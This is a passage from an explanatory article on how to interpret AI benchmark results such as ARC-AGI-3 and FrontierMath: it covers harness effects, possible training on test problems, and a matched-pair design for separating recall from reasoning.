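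At "none", Astra could still build on the record of earlier moves, so its high score there doesn't mean that it played without inference. The score does suggest that the adapter had some advantage besides preserving hidden reasoning, because at that setting there should be little or none to preserve. The dip at "low" in the Standard harness is harder to explain, but perhaps the model moves some of its working from its notes into hidden reasoning, which the harness then discards.

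Both scores depend on the harness as well as the model, because software has to select the model's input at each move. ARC Prize doesn't describe either harness as providing rules or solutions, so Astra apparently had to work out the games in both. The 99.9% score shows that it could when its earlier work stayed available. The 62.7% score also depends on whether it recorded the right information. The higher score is more informative about sustained inference, because a harness that discards earlier results removes what later steps depend on. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, since they all use the same interface.

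TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

Harnesses may make an even bigger difference for other models. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for AI agents, reports that score for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. The higher score is self-reported, and to interpret it, outsiders would need to know whether the harness only stored the model's work or also helped to solve the games.

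The human comparison needs similar care. Every game is solvable by people, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only 48% on the public ones. The score depends on how many actions each person took as well as on whether they solved the games.

### Saturated benchmarks

Models have quickly reached high scores on benchmarks that seemed far beyond them. ARC-AGI-3 is the successor to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize says its tests have to advance with the models. When it launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. When FrontierMath's hardest tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the new model.

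Part of the rise on FrontierMath comes from correcting the benchmark. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 19 of the tier's original 50 problems, so even a perfect solver might have scored only about 62% on the first version. But faulty problems can't explain a score as low as 5%, so most of the improvement must be real, and the 5% was not a lasting limit on language models.

Even a score near 100% doesn't show how the model got its answers. FrontierMath checks only the final answer, which is often a number, and lets the model run code, so a model could derive the answer, recognise a known result, or compute small cases and guess the pattern. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of its problems. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on those problems, though the funding and access aren't evidence that it did.

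ARC-AGI-3's hidden games are harder to solve by direct recall, but anyone can play 25 public ones. If the games are similar enough, training on others like them could teach a model useful templates, as training on reworded questions did. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra's result amounts to general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

A near-perfect score on one set of research-level problems is a poor guide to performance on another. Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier but settled only two of Epoch AI's 68 open conjectures at the first attempt. The gap doesn't show that Astra solved FrontierMath by recall, because the conjectures were harder and required formal proofs.

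### How to test where recall ends

To find where recall ends, an experimenter has to vary how familiar a problem is while keeping its difficulty the same. The simplest method is to use matched pairs, such as the original and altered riddles. The experimenter can check whether one version is harder by testing people who know neither. Testing people who know the original can also show whether familiarity misleads humans as well as models. The riddle study lacked this last comparison.

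Testing at only two levels of familiarity can't show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly. A better benchmark would start with the published wording, then change the names and numbers, and then change the structure, with people tested at each stage to check difficulty. Some problems should be written after the model's training has ended and kept private. Because even new problems can fit an old template, Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend using a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If the score rises only on the first benchmark, the model may have learned that test's format.

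The experimenter should run every version with thinking on and off, in the same harness, and report how many responses hit the output limit. They should also disable tools that could look up the answer, or inspect the logs for copying.

The published results should include each problem separately, since averages can hide very different behaviour, as they did with moral rankings. Suppose two models each solve 80 of 100 original problems and 60 of the altered versions:

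| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solves both versions | 60 | 45 |
| Solves only the original | 20 | 35 |
| Solves only the altered version | 0 | 15 |
| Solves neither | 20 | 5 |

Model A fails on 20 altered problems whose originals it can solve, and never solves an altered problem whose original it fails. Template matching would produce this pattern, provided people find the two versions equally hard. Model B's results are close to the 48, 32, 12 and 8 expected if success on one version were independent of success on the other. It may simply be unreliable, and less reliable on the altered problems. Running each problem ten times would show whether Model B keeps failing on the same ones.
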